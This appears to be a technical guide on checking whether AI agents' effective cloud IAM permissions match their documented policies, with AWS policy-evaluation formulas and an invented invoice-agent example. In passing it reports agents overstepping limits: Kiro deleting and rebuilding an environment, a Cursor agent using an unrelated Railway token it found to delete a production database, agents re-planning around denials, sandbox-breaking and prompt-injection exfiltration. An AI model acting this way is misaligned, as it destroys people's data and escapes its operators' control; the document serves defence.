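# Checking whether an AI agent's effective permissions match its documented IAM policy

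## Agents as cloud identities, and the four sets of permissions to compare

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and software tools carry them out. A company may run an agent in the cloud, on services rented from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google or Microsoft, where it might read files, update a database or send mail. For each request, the provider's identity and access management (IAM) system checks whether the identity making it may take that action on that resource. A company that governs its agents also keeps a written policy listing what each may do. Checking an agent's permissions means finding out what IAM would let it do and comparing that with the written policy.

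In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, failed for 13 hours in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a Financial Times report from two months later. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make certain changes, and Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment. The newspaper added that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the operator, with the operator's permissions, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval.

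Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and argued that the same misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or a person working by hand. It also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using "a role with broader permissions than expected", and that, by default, Kiro requests authorisation before it acts. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

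The two accounts differ much more over blame than over mechanism. If Kiro deleted the environment, it could do so only because the role it ran under had permission to delete it. Without that permission, the attempt would have ended in an error message. Calling the permissions "broader than expected" implies that someone expected a narrower set, but Amazon's statement lists neither the expected permissions nor the actual ones, so an outsider cannot compare them, though someone inside the company could have done so before December.

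Kiro's request for authorisation is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The tool asks its user for approval without involving IAM, and people tend to approve such requests. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's figure that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

### How a cloud authorises a request

Access control has fairly standard components across vendors. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), writing for US federal agencies, describe a system that checks the attributes of a subject, an object, the requested operation and, in some cases, the surrounding circumstances against policy. AWS calls the subject a principal, which is any identity that can make a request: a person, a service account or a role. It calls the operation an action and the object a resource, and it expresses the circumstances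 as conditions.

AWS's *How IAM works* sets out the steps. The principal first authenticates, which means proving with credentials that it is who it purports to be. It then sends a request, and AWS gathers the details into what it calls the request context: the action, the resource, the principal, environment data such as the network address and the time, and data about the resource such as its tags. IAM finds the policies that apply to this context and decides. On AWS most policies are short files in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, and a statement in one might look like this:

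```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::supplier-invoices/*",
  "Condition": {"IpAddress": {"aws:SourceIp": "203.0.113.0/24"}}
}
```

A principal with this statement in its policy may read any file in the supplier-invoices storage bucket if the request comes from the given range of network addresses. It may not delete those files, because deleting is a separate action and IAM denies by default any action that nobody has granted. The main exception is the root user, the account's original owner login, which can generally do everything. If the action were "s3:*", the statement would also allow deletion and everything else the storage service can do to those files.

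An explicit allow in an applicable policy overrides the default denial, but an explicit deny in any applicable policy overrides every allow. Some policies, such as those a company sets at the organisation level above its individual accounts, can only limit what other policies grant. Where such a policy exists, it must also allow the request. A reader therefore cannot tell from a single policy file what the principal can do, because another policy may add or remove permissions.

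### How an agent comes to hold permissions

Software needs an identity, just as an employee does. A service account is an identity made for software. In AWS, this identity is usually a role, which has its own permissions but no lasting password. A person or program assumes the role for a limited time and receives temporary credentials.

The language model inside an agent produces a tool call, which is text that names a tool and its arguments. Ordinary code, not the model, turns that text into a cloud request and signs it with whatever credentials the code has. IAM then evaluates the role behind those credentials. Its decision does not ordinarily depend on whether a person, a script or a model chose the action.

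According to Parkinson and colleagues, an agent can get its credentials in two ways. Either a user delegates authority so that the agent acts on the user's behalf, or the company issues authority to the agent's own identity. In both cases the authority is fixed when it is issued, and the part of the agent that plans its actions cannot see it. The Financial Times reported that Kiro worked with delegated authority, so it could do whatever the engineer's role allowed.

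Many deployments mix the two. AWS sells a service for such cases, AgentCore Identity, which it says keeps agents' identities in a central directory and users' access tokens in a vault, and helps secure the keys that agents need for outside tools. An agent set up this way may act under its own role in one step and with a user's token in the next. Microsoft reports that teams consistently fail to give a clear answer about which identity an agent is acting under, and that the gap shows up during incidents, when logs may record which tool ran but not who authorised the action or under what role. It recommends treating each agent as a separate principal, with a dedicated identity, a named owner and a written statement of what it may do and why.

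Amazon is moving in the same direction. On 1 December 2026 it announced AWS IAM for Agents, which will give every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*. It is still unclear how the new identities will relate to existing roles. KBY Technologies points out that an agent running under a broad role has that role's access, however its identity is labelled. A separate identity makes an agent's permissions easier to find and attribute, but doesn't by itself narrow them.

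An agent's permissions also differ from its list of tools. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes tool availability, which determines what an agent can invoke, from authorisation, which determines what it is allowed to do. An agent with no "delete invoice" tool can still delete invoices if it has a general-purpose command line and a role that permits deletion.

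### Least privilege

Security engineers judge permissions by the principle of least privilege, under which an identity should hold only the permissions its work requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the principle to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975 and says that, in its strict form, it applies to each individual task. According to the paper, enterprises assigned permissions by role instead because no one could re-provision a person for every task. That reason applies less to agents, because an agent's task arrives as text that a program can read, and the program could work out the permissions anew each time. The first principle for autonomous agents in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is that they should have the minimum permissions for the current task and context, and that these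 should change as the task changes.

An agent is useful because it can find its own route to a goal. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that this tempts developers to give it a broad set of tools and credentials at the start. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that works on GitHub, a site where programmers keep code in repositories. With a common type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. It needs only two read-only tools in one repository to summarise that repository's open issues. A narrower token would be enough for that task but not for the next one, repairing a broken build, which involves writing code.

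So "what its work requires" can mean the permissions an agent needs for one task or the larger set it needs for all its tasks. A company that assigns an agent a standing role has to grant the larger set. It can get closer to the smaller set by granting rarely needed permissions for limited periods, as Microsoft advises, but it then has to know which ones are rarely needed.

### Two things called a policy document

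"Does the agent match its policy?" is ambiguous because "policy" has two meanings. In AWS, a policy is a JSON file that defines the permissions of the identity or resource it is attached to, and IAM enforces it. To a manager or an auditor, the policy is the approved record of intent, such as a signed access request, a purpose statement, or a page in a register of agents.

The documented policy is the statement of what the agent may do, as approved by somebody with the authority to approve it. Checking permissions against this approved record is more demanding than checking them against the enforced file, because it can also reveal mistakes in the file. A check against the file catches only what other policies add to it or take away. If the file mistakenly contains a pattern that covers the payroll folder as well as the invoices, the check passes. The record and the file may be the same text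 in a company that reviews its infrastructure code and deploys from it, though even there a reviewer may have approved an asterisk without working out what it covers.

Zhou and Zhang show how a restriction can vanish between the record and its enforcement without any component failing. A user allows an agent to send one particular summary to one person, Alice. The structured policy records this correctly. The system that issues the credential then reduces it to a general permission to send mail. The mail service checks the credential, finds it valid and delivers whatever the agent sends to whomever it names. Their condition for avoiding this is

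$$\alpha(\mathcal{E}(M(P))) \subseteq [\![P]\!]$$

Here $P$ is the approved policy, $M(P)$ is the set of credentials and rules that implement it, and $\mathcal{E}(M(P))$ is everything those controls allow to happen. The function $\alpha$ translates these effects into the policy's vocabulary, and $[\![P]\!]$ is the set of effects the policy permits. After translation, every effect the controls allow must be in $[\![P]\!]$, which does not include a message to Bob.

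An implementation that blocks something the policy permits still satisfies the condition, and Zhou and Zhang accept the resulting loss of useful work. That is the right priority for preventing harm. A company that also wants its agent to do its job needs to check whether the implementation blocks anything the policy permits. It also needs to establish which permissions the job requires, because both the policy and the implementation can differ from them.

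### The four sets

Four sets of permissions are therefore in play. A permission is one action on one resource, with any conditions attached.

- D, the documented permissions: what the approved written policy allows the agent.
- E, the effective permissions: everything the agent's identities would in fact be allowed to do, once all applicable policies are combined.
- U, the used permissions: what logs show the agent exercising in a stated period.
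- N, the needed permissions: what the agent must have to do all its assigned tasks, including rare ones.

E includes more than the permissions of the role named after the agent. Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's "effective authority" as whatever it can cause the deployment to perform, directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach, so a check that covers only the named role will underestimate E.

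Each difference between two sets has its own meaning, and most call for different repairs. E − D, the permissions in E but not in D, is undocumented access, meaning the agent can do things that no approved document provides for. D − E contains documented permissions that do not work. E − N is excess, and an agent with any permission in this set is over-privileged, whether or not the permission is documented. (E ∩ N) − D contains undocumented dependencies, which are permissions that the agent has and needs but that nobody wrote down.

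Undocumented access thus consists of excess, which the company should remove, and dependency, which it cannot remove without breaking some task. E and D alone are not enough to tell them apart, because the two differ in whether the permissions are in N.

N is also the hardest of the four to find. An engineer can read D in a document, compute E from the policies in force, and get U from the logs. For a conventional program, an engineer can partly work out N by reading the source code. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026), a study of over-privilege in small cloud programs, takes this approach. An agent's code contains its tools but not its plans, which the model generates as it works. Zhou and Zhang conclude that need depends on the plan. In their example, an agent could prepare a report from approved records locally, or it could pull a broader dataset and send it to an outside analysis service.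 The second plan may need every permission it uses, but the task doesn't need the extra ones. Neha Rungta, a director of applied science at AWS, said at the company's 2026 conference that an agent "should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions" (reported in Albertson, *Agents at the center*, 2026). But the choice of plan largely determines which permissions the agent will need. N has a definite value only after someone has decided which ways of doing the work are acceptable.

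U cannot stand in for N, because each may contain permissions the other lacks. A rare task may not have come up in the period, so that N contains permissions missing from U. An agent may also use permissions it does not need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test over 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time, although a less privileged one would have sufficed.

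### The invoice agent

In an invented example, a company runs an invoice agent in AWS. Every working day, the agent reads suppliers' invoices from a storage bucket and enters them in the ledger. If an invoice has a problem, the agent writes to the supplier. On the last day of each quarter, it also reads a table of exchange rates and converts open foreign-currency invoices at that day's rate. The head of finance has signed an access record that lists three permissions: read invoices, write to the ledger, and send mail. An engineer has worked out the agent's effective permissions and pulled 30 days of logs.

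| Permission | Documented (D) | Effective (E) | Used in 30 days (U) | Needed (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Write ledger | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Send mail | yes | no | no | yes |
| Delete invoices | no | yes | no | no |
| Read payroll | no | yes | no | no |
| Read exchange rates | no | yes | no | yes, at quarter-end |

E − D contains three permissions: delete invoices, read payroll and read exchange rates. D − E contains send mail, which the head of finance approved but the agent cannot do. E − N contains delete invoices and read payroll. The undocumented dependency, (E ∩ N) − D, is read exchange rates. N − E and D − N are also worth computing. N − E, what the agent needs but lacks, is again send mail, so the role is missing a needed permission, rather than the document listing an outdated one. D − N is empty, so the head of finance approved nothing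 the agent doesn't need.

Counting the permissions would not have revealed most of these differences. The document lists three permissions, the agent needs four, and the role has five, of which three are correct.

Now suppose that the engineer, wanting to follow least privilege, trims the role to the permissions recorded in the logs. AWS's Access Analyzer can generate a policy from an identity's recent activity. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) recommends using the analyzer regularly but warns that the generated policy "might be too strict". Here E − U is delete invoices, read payroll and read exchange rates, so the engineer removes all three. The agent works normally for weeks because its daily work needs only the two remaining permissions. On the last day of the quarter, it requests the exchange rates, and IAM denies the request by default because no statement allows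 it.

A script would probably stop at that point with an error, but an agent may keep going. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may respond to a timeout by re-planning, changing its arguments or switching tools, and a refusal could well have the same effect. The invoice agent might take a rate from an old invoice or use one the model learned in training, and it still has permission to write the result to the ledger.

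Most other 30-day windows the engineer could have chosen would also have missed a quarter-end, and their logs would not have shown that the permission matters. A 30-day window chosen at random includes a quarter-end only about a third of the time. A 92-day window would always include one, but could still miss a task that runs once a year.

Checking the access record would not have prevented the engineer's mistake either, because E − D and E − U are the same three permissions in this case. Both the logs and the document omit the quarter-end task. It fell outside the period the logs cover, and whoever wrote the document left it out. An engineer who compared the two would find that they agree on what to remove, and would naturally take the agreement as confirmation.

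The proper repair is to remove the permissions to delete invoices and read payroll from the role and add permission to send mail. Permission to read exchange rates should be added to the access record if the head of finance agrees that the agent should have it. Otherwise, somebody else has to do the quarter-end conversion.

The engineer should remove the agent's payroll access before granting the missing mail permission. Parkinson and colleagues warn about agents that combine private data, content from untrusted sources and a channel to the outside, because an instruction hidden in the content can steer such an agent into sending the data out. This agent already has access to payroll, which is private data, and to suppliers' invoices, which come from outsiders. The missing mail permission currently closes off one obvious way to send the data out. An engineer who fixes the mail first, because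 users complain about it, would open that route while the agent still has payroll access.

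## Finding every identity an agent can act through

The effective permissions in the invoice agent's table are complete only if the engineer knew every identity the agent could use, so a check starts by listing those identities.

### What the inventory records

The inventory links each agent to a named owner and to the identities it can act through. It also links each identity to its policies and credentials. Credentials, such as passwords, access keys and tokens, need their own entries because one identity may have several with different permissions. One credential can also give access to another. For example, a role may have permission to assume a second role or to read a password from a vault. The engineer checks each credential for access to others until there are no new ones to add.

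If $R(a)$ is the set of credentials that agent $a$ can reach in this way, its effective permissions are

$$E(a) = \bigcup_{c \in R(a)} \bigl( E(i_c) \cap S(c) \bigr)$$

Here $i_c$ is the identity that credential $c$ belongs to, $E(i_c)$ is the set of everything that identity may do, and $S(c)$ is the set of actions allowed by any further limits on the credential itself. An ordinary password has no such limits, so $S(c)$ contains every action. Leaving out a credential can only shrink the union or leave it unchanged, so an omission can only make the agent look safer than it is.

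An engineer can build the inventory by listing the known agent deployments and reading their settings, but this misses any agent that nobody registered. The engineer can also list every role and service account and find out which program uses each one. In AWS, each role's trust policy helps with this second approach because it lists who may assume the role. If the audit log shows activity by an identity that nobody can match to a program, that identity may belong to an unregistered agent.

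Many companies lack even a current list of their agents. *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, ran for Strata, an identity vendor. Of the organisations surveyed, 21% kept a real-time registry of their agents and 32% kept records that were not real-time. Another 32% planned to build a registry within a year, and 8% had none. The published summary omits the number of respondents, so it is hard to judge how precise these figures are.

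An agent's owner can be hard to identify too. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on another Alliance survey, of 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Asked who was mainly responsible for how agents log in and get access, 28% named the security team, 21% development or engineering, 19% IT and only 9% the identity team. Another 9% said there was no clear owner. The inventory needs to list an owner for each agent because someone who knows the agent's job has to decide which permissions it requires.

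### The assigned account and the platform's default

A dedicated service account is the easiest identity to find because it normally appears in the settings of the service that runs the agent. It also appears in the audit log. Entries in AWS's log, CloudTrail, include the role and a session name, which labels one period of use. By default, though, CloudTrail doesn't record reads of individual files in storage, so the invoice agent's main activity would be missing until somebody turned that logging on.

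If nobody chooses an account for an agent, the platform may supply one. Google Cloud uses accounts called service agents, which Google creates and manages so that its services can reach a customer's resources. Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI systems, has one for the agents that customers deploy on it. *Double Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that this account could by default read all the storage buckets in the customer's project, the unit in which Google Cloud groups resources. If a company deployed an invoice agent this way and kept its payroll files in a bucket in the same project, the agent's account could read them even though nobody at the company had decided that it should.

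Unit 42 reproduces the permissions from Google's documentation, so a customer could have looked them up after learning that the account existed. In response, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses, and advised customers to supply their own service account instead of using the default. SecurityWeek's *Google Addresses Vertex Security Issues After Researchers Weaponize AI Agents* describes the same response. Neither source says that Google narrowed the default permissions, so a customer who keeps the default should look up what it currently allows.

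To find such accounts, an engineer has to look beyond the ones the company created. Google's console omits Google's own service agents from the list of who has access unless the viewer ticks a box to include them. In the audit log, these service agents appear under long Google-owned addresses that are easy to dismiss as the platform's internal traffic. Each project has one default account per product, so agents in the same project that run on that account share an identity.

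A separate account helps only if its permissions are narrow. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* warns that predefined roles, which are ready-made sets of permissions, often contain more than a customer needs, and it recommends custom roles. In its example, a custom role with a single permission lets a service account request predictions from a model's endpoint but not control the endpoint.

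### Users' roles and OAuth scopes

An agent that a developer starts from a laptop often uses whatever login is active there, much as Kiro used the engineer's role. A list of service accounts won't show this, so whoever runs the check has to find out how people start each agent and whose credentials are present when they do. If a whole group of users can start the agent, its effective permissions depend on who launched it.

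When an agent acts under a user's identity, the audit log shows the user's name on both the agent's requests and the user's own. In Baron's survey, 31% of respondents said that agents in their organisation acted under a human user's identity, and 68% could not "very clearly" tell agents' actions from people's. The executive summary omits "very", which makes the result sound worse, because the 68% may include people who could tell them apart fairly well. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever initiated it. Both results can be true because a log may show that a request came from an engineer's session without showing whether the engineer or the agent made it.

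A user can also give an agent part of their access through OAuth, a standard for letting one program use an account on another service without the password. The resulting token has scopes, which define the kinds of request it can be used for, such as reading a calendar. Both IAM and the scopes, $S(c)$ in the formula, must allow a request. For example, an agent with a user's read-only token for a shared drive cannot delete files there, even if the user can.

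The Vertex AI agents that Unit 42 examined had the opposite imbalance, with scopes broader than their IAM permissions. Their default scopes, which customers could not edit, covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, but the agents could not access those services because Google does not grant the necessary IAM permissions by default. Unit 42 calls the scopes a latent risk. Because they are so broad, IAM is the only limit left, and if an administrator later grants a permission by mistake, the agent can use it immediately.

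The inventory should list each token's scopes and the user or service account behind it. Office suite administrators can usually see which outside applications hold tokens for which users, and with what scopes. The suite's log can also record the application next to the user's name. Administrators can then distinguish the agent's requests from the user's if the agent has its own application entry, but not if it uses the user's login.

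### Tool servers and sub-agents

Many agents reach databases and outside services through a tool server, a separate program that receives the agent's tool calls and carries them out. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tool servers. The server has its own credentials, often a database login with wider rights than its tools need. The agent never sees the password, but it can do anything the server's tools can do with that login.

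The tools set the limit $S(c)$ in the formula. A tool that fetches one invoice by number exposes very little of the login's access, while a tool that runs any query the agent writes exposes all of it. The agent's settings list the servers, but each server's login is in that server's own settings, and another team or company may run the server. The database log shows the server's login whichever agent made the call. To attribute a query to an agent, the engineer has to match the log entry with the server's record of tool calls, if the server keeps one.

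An agent may also delegate part of a job to a sub-agent. If the sub-agent runs on the first agent's credentials, it adds no permissions, and the log shows a single identity for both. If it has its own role, the first agent can act through that role by delegating tasks, so the inventory has to include the role. The code that launches sub-agents shows which ones exist. On AWS, when a program uses one role to assume another, a log entry connects the two. The program can also set a "source identity", a name that stays with later sessions so that an engineer can trace them back to the first one.

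### Credentials that nobody assigned

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment. When some credentials did not match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found a Railway token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume with one request. The volume held the production database and its backups.

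Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He says nothing in Railway's process for creating it warned him that it could also delete production volumes, and his company would never have stored it if it had known. In his view, every Railway token was "effectively root", with no way to restrict it by operation, environment or resource.

Railway disagreed on that last point. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for the company that customers could already choose among several levels of access. An account token works everywhere in the account, a workspace token in one workspace, and a project token in one project or even one environment. OAuth tokens, meant for outside applications, carry only the permissions the user grants. The PocketOS token was an account token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that the process "didn't make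 it obvious which one to pick" and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

Tokens could be narrower than Crane thought, though perhaps not in the way he needed. Account, workspace and project tokens differ in where they apply, and Abdelwahab describes no way to limit one to a kind of operation, such as managing domains. A token for managing production domains has to work in production, where the database also was, so even a project token might have allowed the same deletion.

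Railway recovered the data, which its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Before the incident, customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's dashboard, but deletions through the API took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both and also delays the deletion of backups. It says it will review how customers create tokens. The delays make a mistaken deletion recoverable but don't reduce any token's permissions, so an old account token in another company's files still carries all of its permissions.

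A search for stray credentials would probably have found this one. Secret scanners search files for text that looks like a key or token, and an engineer can run one on the agent's machine with the agent's file access, so that it covers the files the agent can open. Establishing what the token could do would have been harder than finding it. An inventory entry reading "token for managing domains" would have been right about the token's purpose but badly wrong about its permissions. The inventory has to record what the issuer will accept from the token, which in this case meant looking up its level in Railway's system.

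A stray token can still be harmful even if it is old. In Baron's survey, 33% of respondents did not know how often their organisation replaced its agents' credentials, and 9% said rarely or never. The audit log may not help much in tracing a token's use. Abdelwahab says Railway's interface treated the agent's request just like one from a deployment script. A log of such requests could identify the token but not necessarily the program that used it.

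Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic's new model breaks out of its sandbox, the closed environment it runs in, less than before, but a company should still inventory both what an agent can reach and what someone has assigned to it.

### Shared identities

In Baron's survey, 43% of respondents said that agents in their organisation used a shared or generic service account, and 36% said that agents had a dedicated identity. Respondents could give several answers, and 52% named an application or workload identity, which belongs to a piece of software and may serve more than one agent. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions. The survey suggests that shared accounts are common, but its exact figures are less reliable. Even a random sample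 of 228 would give each figure a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the gap between 43% and 36% means little.

Sharing makes least privilege impossible unless the agents need the same permissions. Suppose that agents 1 to $n$ use one role, and that agent $j$ needs the permissions $N_j$. The role must allow everything that any of them needs, so agent $k$ has the excess

$$\Bigl( \bigcup_{j=1}^{n} N_j \Bigr) \setminus N_k$$

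even after an engineer has trimmed the role perfectly. If one agent reads invoices and another reads payroll, each can do both. The written policy may state the right permissions for each agent, but IAM cannot enforce the difference.

The logs have the same problem. If an agent uses the role to read a payroll file, the log entry alone does not show which agent it was. On AWS, a program that assumes a role can give each session a name. If every agent always uses its own session name, an engineer can separate the log entries by agent, but each agent can still do everything the role allows.

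Sharing an account also makes it harder to stop an agent that misbehaves. In the survey, 49% of respondents said they would limit an agent's access by disabling the identity it uses. Disabling a shared account also stops every other agent and program that uses it, so whoever is on duty may hesitate.

### The invoice agent's inventory

For the invoice agent, the engineer goes through each possible source of authority in turn.

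| Source of authority | What the engineer finds | Effective permissions it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned account | A role named after the agent | All five in the earlier table |
| Platform default | None, because somebody chose a role at deployment | None |
| Launching user | None, because a scheduler starts the agent | None |
| OAuth tokens | None | None |
| Tool servers | A ledger tool that runs under the agent's own role | None beyond the role's |
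| Sub-agents | None | None |
| Stray credentials | A former employee's access key in an old settings file, now inactive | None while it stays inactive |

The role accounts for all the agent's effective permissions, so the earlier table was complete. The engineer deletes the old key anyway, because an administrator could reactivate it without knowing that the agent can read it. The accounts-payable manager agrees to be the agent's owner.

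The engineer also reads the role's trust policy, which lists a second agent. The finance department used that agent to summarise payroll until retiring it in the spring, which probably explains why the role can read payroll. The engineer removes the retired agent from the trust policy so that nobody can bring it back under the same role.

Retiring the payroll agent also made the 30-day log easier to read, because only the invoice agent was using the role and every entry belonged to it. If the payroll agent had still been running, its reads would have appeared under the same role, and the engineer might have marked the payroll permission as used by the invoice agent and left it in place.

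## Working out what an identity can do

After the inventory, the engineer has one identity to examine, the invoice agent's role. A developer gave the role a policy called invoice-agent, which allows it to read invoices, write to the ledger and send mail. The head of finance approved exactly these three permissions. In practice, the role cannot send mail, and it can also delete invoices, read payroll and read exchange rates. An engineer who opened only the policy file would miss these differences and report a perfect match.

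Three other policies account for the difference.

| Policy | Where it applies | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| invoice-agent | The role | Allows reading invoices, writing to the ledger and sending mail |
| finance-dev | The role | Allows deleting invoices and reading exchange rates |
| Payroll bucket policy | The payroll storage bucket | Allows the role to read payroll files |
| Organisation-level policy | The whole account | Denies sending mail |

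The developers added finance-dev while building the agent and forgot to remove it. The payroll bucket policy dates from when the payroll agent shared the role. The engineer has to know how AWS combines these four files before listing the permissions they produce.

### How AWS combines policies

A policy's effect depends on its type. An identity-based policy, such as invoice-agent or finance-dev, grants permissions to a role or user. A resource-based policy belongs to a resource and lists who may use it. A permissions boundary caps what a role or user can receive from other policies but grants nothing itself. A session policy caps a single session of a role, and whoever assumes the role can supply one when requesting temporary credentials. A company can also set two kinds of policy above the account level: service control policies, which cap what the account's principals can do, and resource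 control policies, which cap what anybody can do with the account's resources.

AWS's enforcement code checks for an explicit deny first, then for an allow in any organisation-level policies, and only then for a grant (AWS, 2025). *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* states that if the role and the resource are in the same account, an allow in either the identity-based or the resource-based policy is enough, even if the other policy does not mention the request. According to *Policy evaluation logic*, the two kinds of grant form a union, and boundaries and organisation-level policies limit that union to the permissions they also allow.

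For a role and a resource in one account, the rules come to

$$E = \Bigl( \bigl( ((I \cup R_1) \cap B) \cup R_2 \bigr) \cap O \Bigr) \setminus X$$

Here $I$ is what the role's identity-based policies allow, and $R_1$ is what resource-based policies grant to the role by name. $B$ is what the permissions boundary and any session policy allow, $O$ is what the organisation-level policies allow, and $X$ is everything that any policy explicitly denies. $B$ contains every permission if the role has no boundary or session policy, as does $O$ if the company has set no organisation-level policies.

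$R_2$ covers grants that the boundary does not limit. An agent using a role makes its requests as a named session of that role. A boundary limits a bucket policy's grant if the policy names the role, but not if it names the session or opens the bucket to everybody on condition that the requester is using the role. A company could block the invoice role's payroll access with a boundary that lists only the approved permissions, because the bucket policy currently names the role. The boundary would not block this access if the policy made the same grant in either of the other two ways.

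Some resources have stricter rules. A role's trust policy and an encryption key's policy must themselves allow the principal, whatever the principal's own policies grant. AWS warns that other services may have similar requirements.

The invoice role has no boundary, and nobody supplies a session policy. The organisation-level policies allow everything except mail. The formula then reduces to $(I \cup R_1) \setminus X$, with

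- $I$ = {read invoices, write ledger, send mail, delete invoices, read exchange rates}
- $R_1$ = {read payroll}
- $X$ = {send mail}

The result is the five effective permissions in the agent's table.

The derivation also shows where to make each repair. The organisation-level deny overrides every allow, so adding another mail permission to the role would change nothing. An administrator has to add an exception to that deny. The role's own policies don't mention payroll, so the engineer has to edit the bucket policy or add an explicit deny to the role. Deleting finance-dev would stop the agent from deleting invoices, but the agent would also lose access to the exchange rates it needs at the end of the quarter.

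### Requests between accounts

The payroll grant is enough only because the bucket is in the agent's account. If the bucket were in a separate account, both accounts would have to allow the request, as AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* explains. In that case the agent could not read payroll, because the role's own policies don't allow the request.

That rule is harder to apply than it sounds. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a role called Ace in account 111 requests read access to a file in a bucket called Photo in account 222.

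In case A, the bucket policy allows account 111 to read the bucket, but Ace has no identity-based policy. AWS denies the request because a grant to an account lets that account's administrator pass the permission on, and nobody has passed it on to Ace. In case B, Ace has a policy that allows reading the bucket, but the bucket has no policy, so AWS denies the request. In case C, the bucket policy allows account 111 to read the bucket and Ace's policy allows the read, so AWS allows the request even though the bucket policy doesn't name Ace.

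Suppose an engineer evaluates each policy on its own to see whether it allows the request.

| Case | Ace's policy allows Ace | Bucket policy allows Ace | Bucket policy allows account 111 | AWS's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | yes | deny |
| B | yes | no | no | deny |
| C | yes | no | yes | allow |

An engineer has to evaluate the bucket policy twice, once with the role and once with the account in its place. A check that uses only the two columns about Ace can't get both case B and case C right, because their entries there are the same, yet AWS denies one request and allows the other.

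The simplified algorithm that Barnett and colleagues give for this example does so. In outline:

```
if any of these three results is an explicit deny, refuse:
    bucket policy evaluated for account 111
    bucket policy evaluated for Ace
    Ace's policy evaluated for Ace

otherwise allow only if
    Ace's policy allows Ace
    and the bucket policy allows Ace or account 111
```

Each evaluation results in an allow, an explicit deny, or an implicit deny, which means that no statement matches. Explicit and implicit denials need separate treatment because a grant elsewhere can make up for only an implicit deny. In case C, the bucket policy evaluated for Ace gives an implicit deny, and the grant to the account makes up for it. Within a single account, too, a bucket policy may allow a role by name while the role's own policy explicitly denies the action. AWS would then refuse access, although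 someone who read only the bucket policy would conclude that the role has it.

### Turning a policy into a formula

Even a single policy can be hard to read, because policies contain patterns. One of AWS's examples denies a user access to every bucket with "log" in its name, to keep him away from log files, but the same pattern would also match a bucket called product-catalogue. There are far too many possible requests to test them all instead.

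In 2018, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, described Zelkova, an AWS tool that translates a policy into a logical formula. The formula has variables for the parts of a request, including the principal $p$, the action $a$ and the resource $r$, and it is true for exactly the requests that the policy allows. Take the sample statement from the first section, which allows reading supplier invoices from one range of network addresses. It becomes roughly

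$$a = \text{s3:GetObject} \;\land\; r \text{ begins with “supplier-invoices/”} \;\land\; (ip \mathbin{\&} m) = 203.0.113.0$$

The mask $m$ keeps the first 24 bits of the 32-bit address and sets the rest to zero, so the last part is true for every address in the range. The full translation also requires the request to include an address.

A tool that translates the pattern "ab\*bc" as "begins with ab and ends with bc" would wrongly accept "abc", which has only one b where the pattern requires two. Zelkova excludes strings where the beginning and end overlap in this way, and it translates more complicated patterns into regular expressions, a standard notation for sets of strings.

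If $\varphi_s$ is the formula for statement $s$, the whole policy becomes

$$\Bigl( \bigvee_{s \in \text{Allow}} \varphi_s \Bigr) \land \lnot \Bigl( \bigvee_{s \in \text{Deny}} \varphi_s \Bigr)$$

A policy allows a request if at least one allow statement matches it and no deny statement does. An engineer can write this rule as a logical formula, add a condition, and pass the result to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a formula over strings, numbers and sets can be made true. The solver either returns values that describe an allowed request that meets the condition, or proves that the policy allows no such request.

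Backes and colleagues give the example of a university bucket. Its policy allows everybody to read the files of course cs240 and denies students the exam answers. A lecturer might read this as giving the answers only to teaching assistants. An engineer could add the condition that $p$ is neither a student nor a teaching assistant, and the solver would find a solution, because the deny statement stops only students and any stranger can read the answer file.

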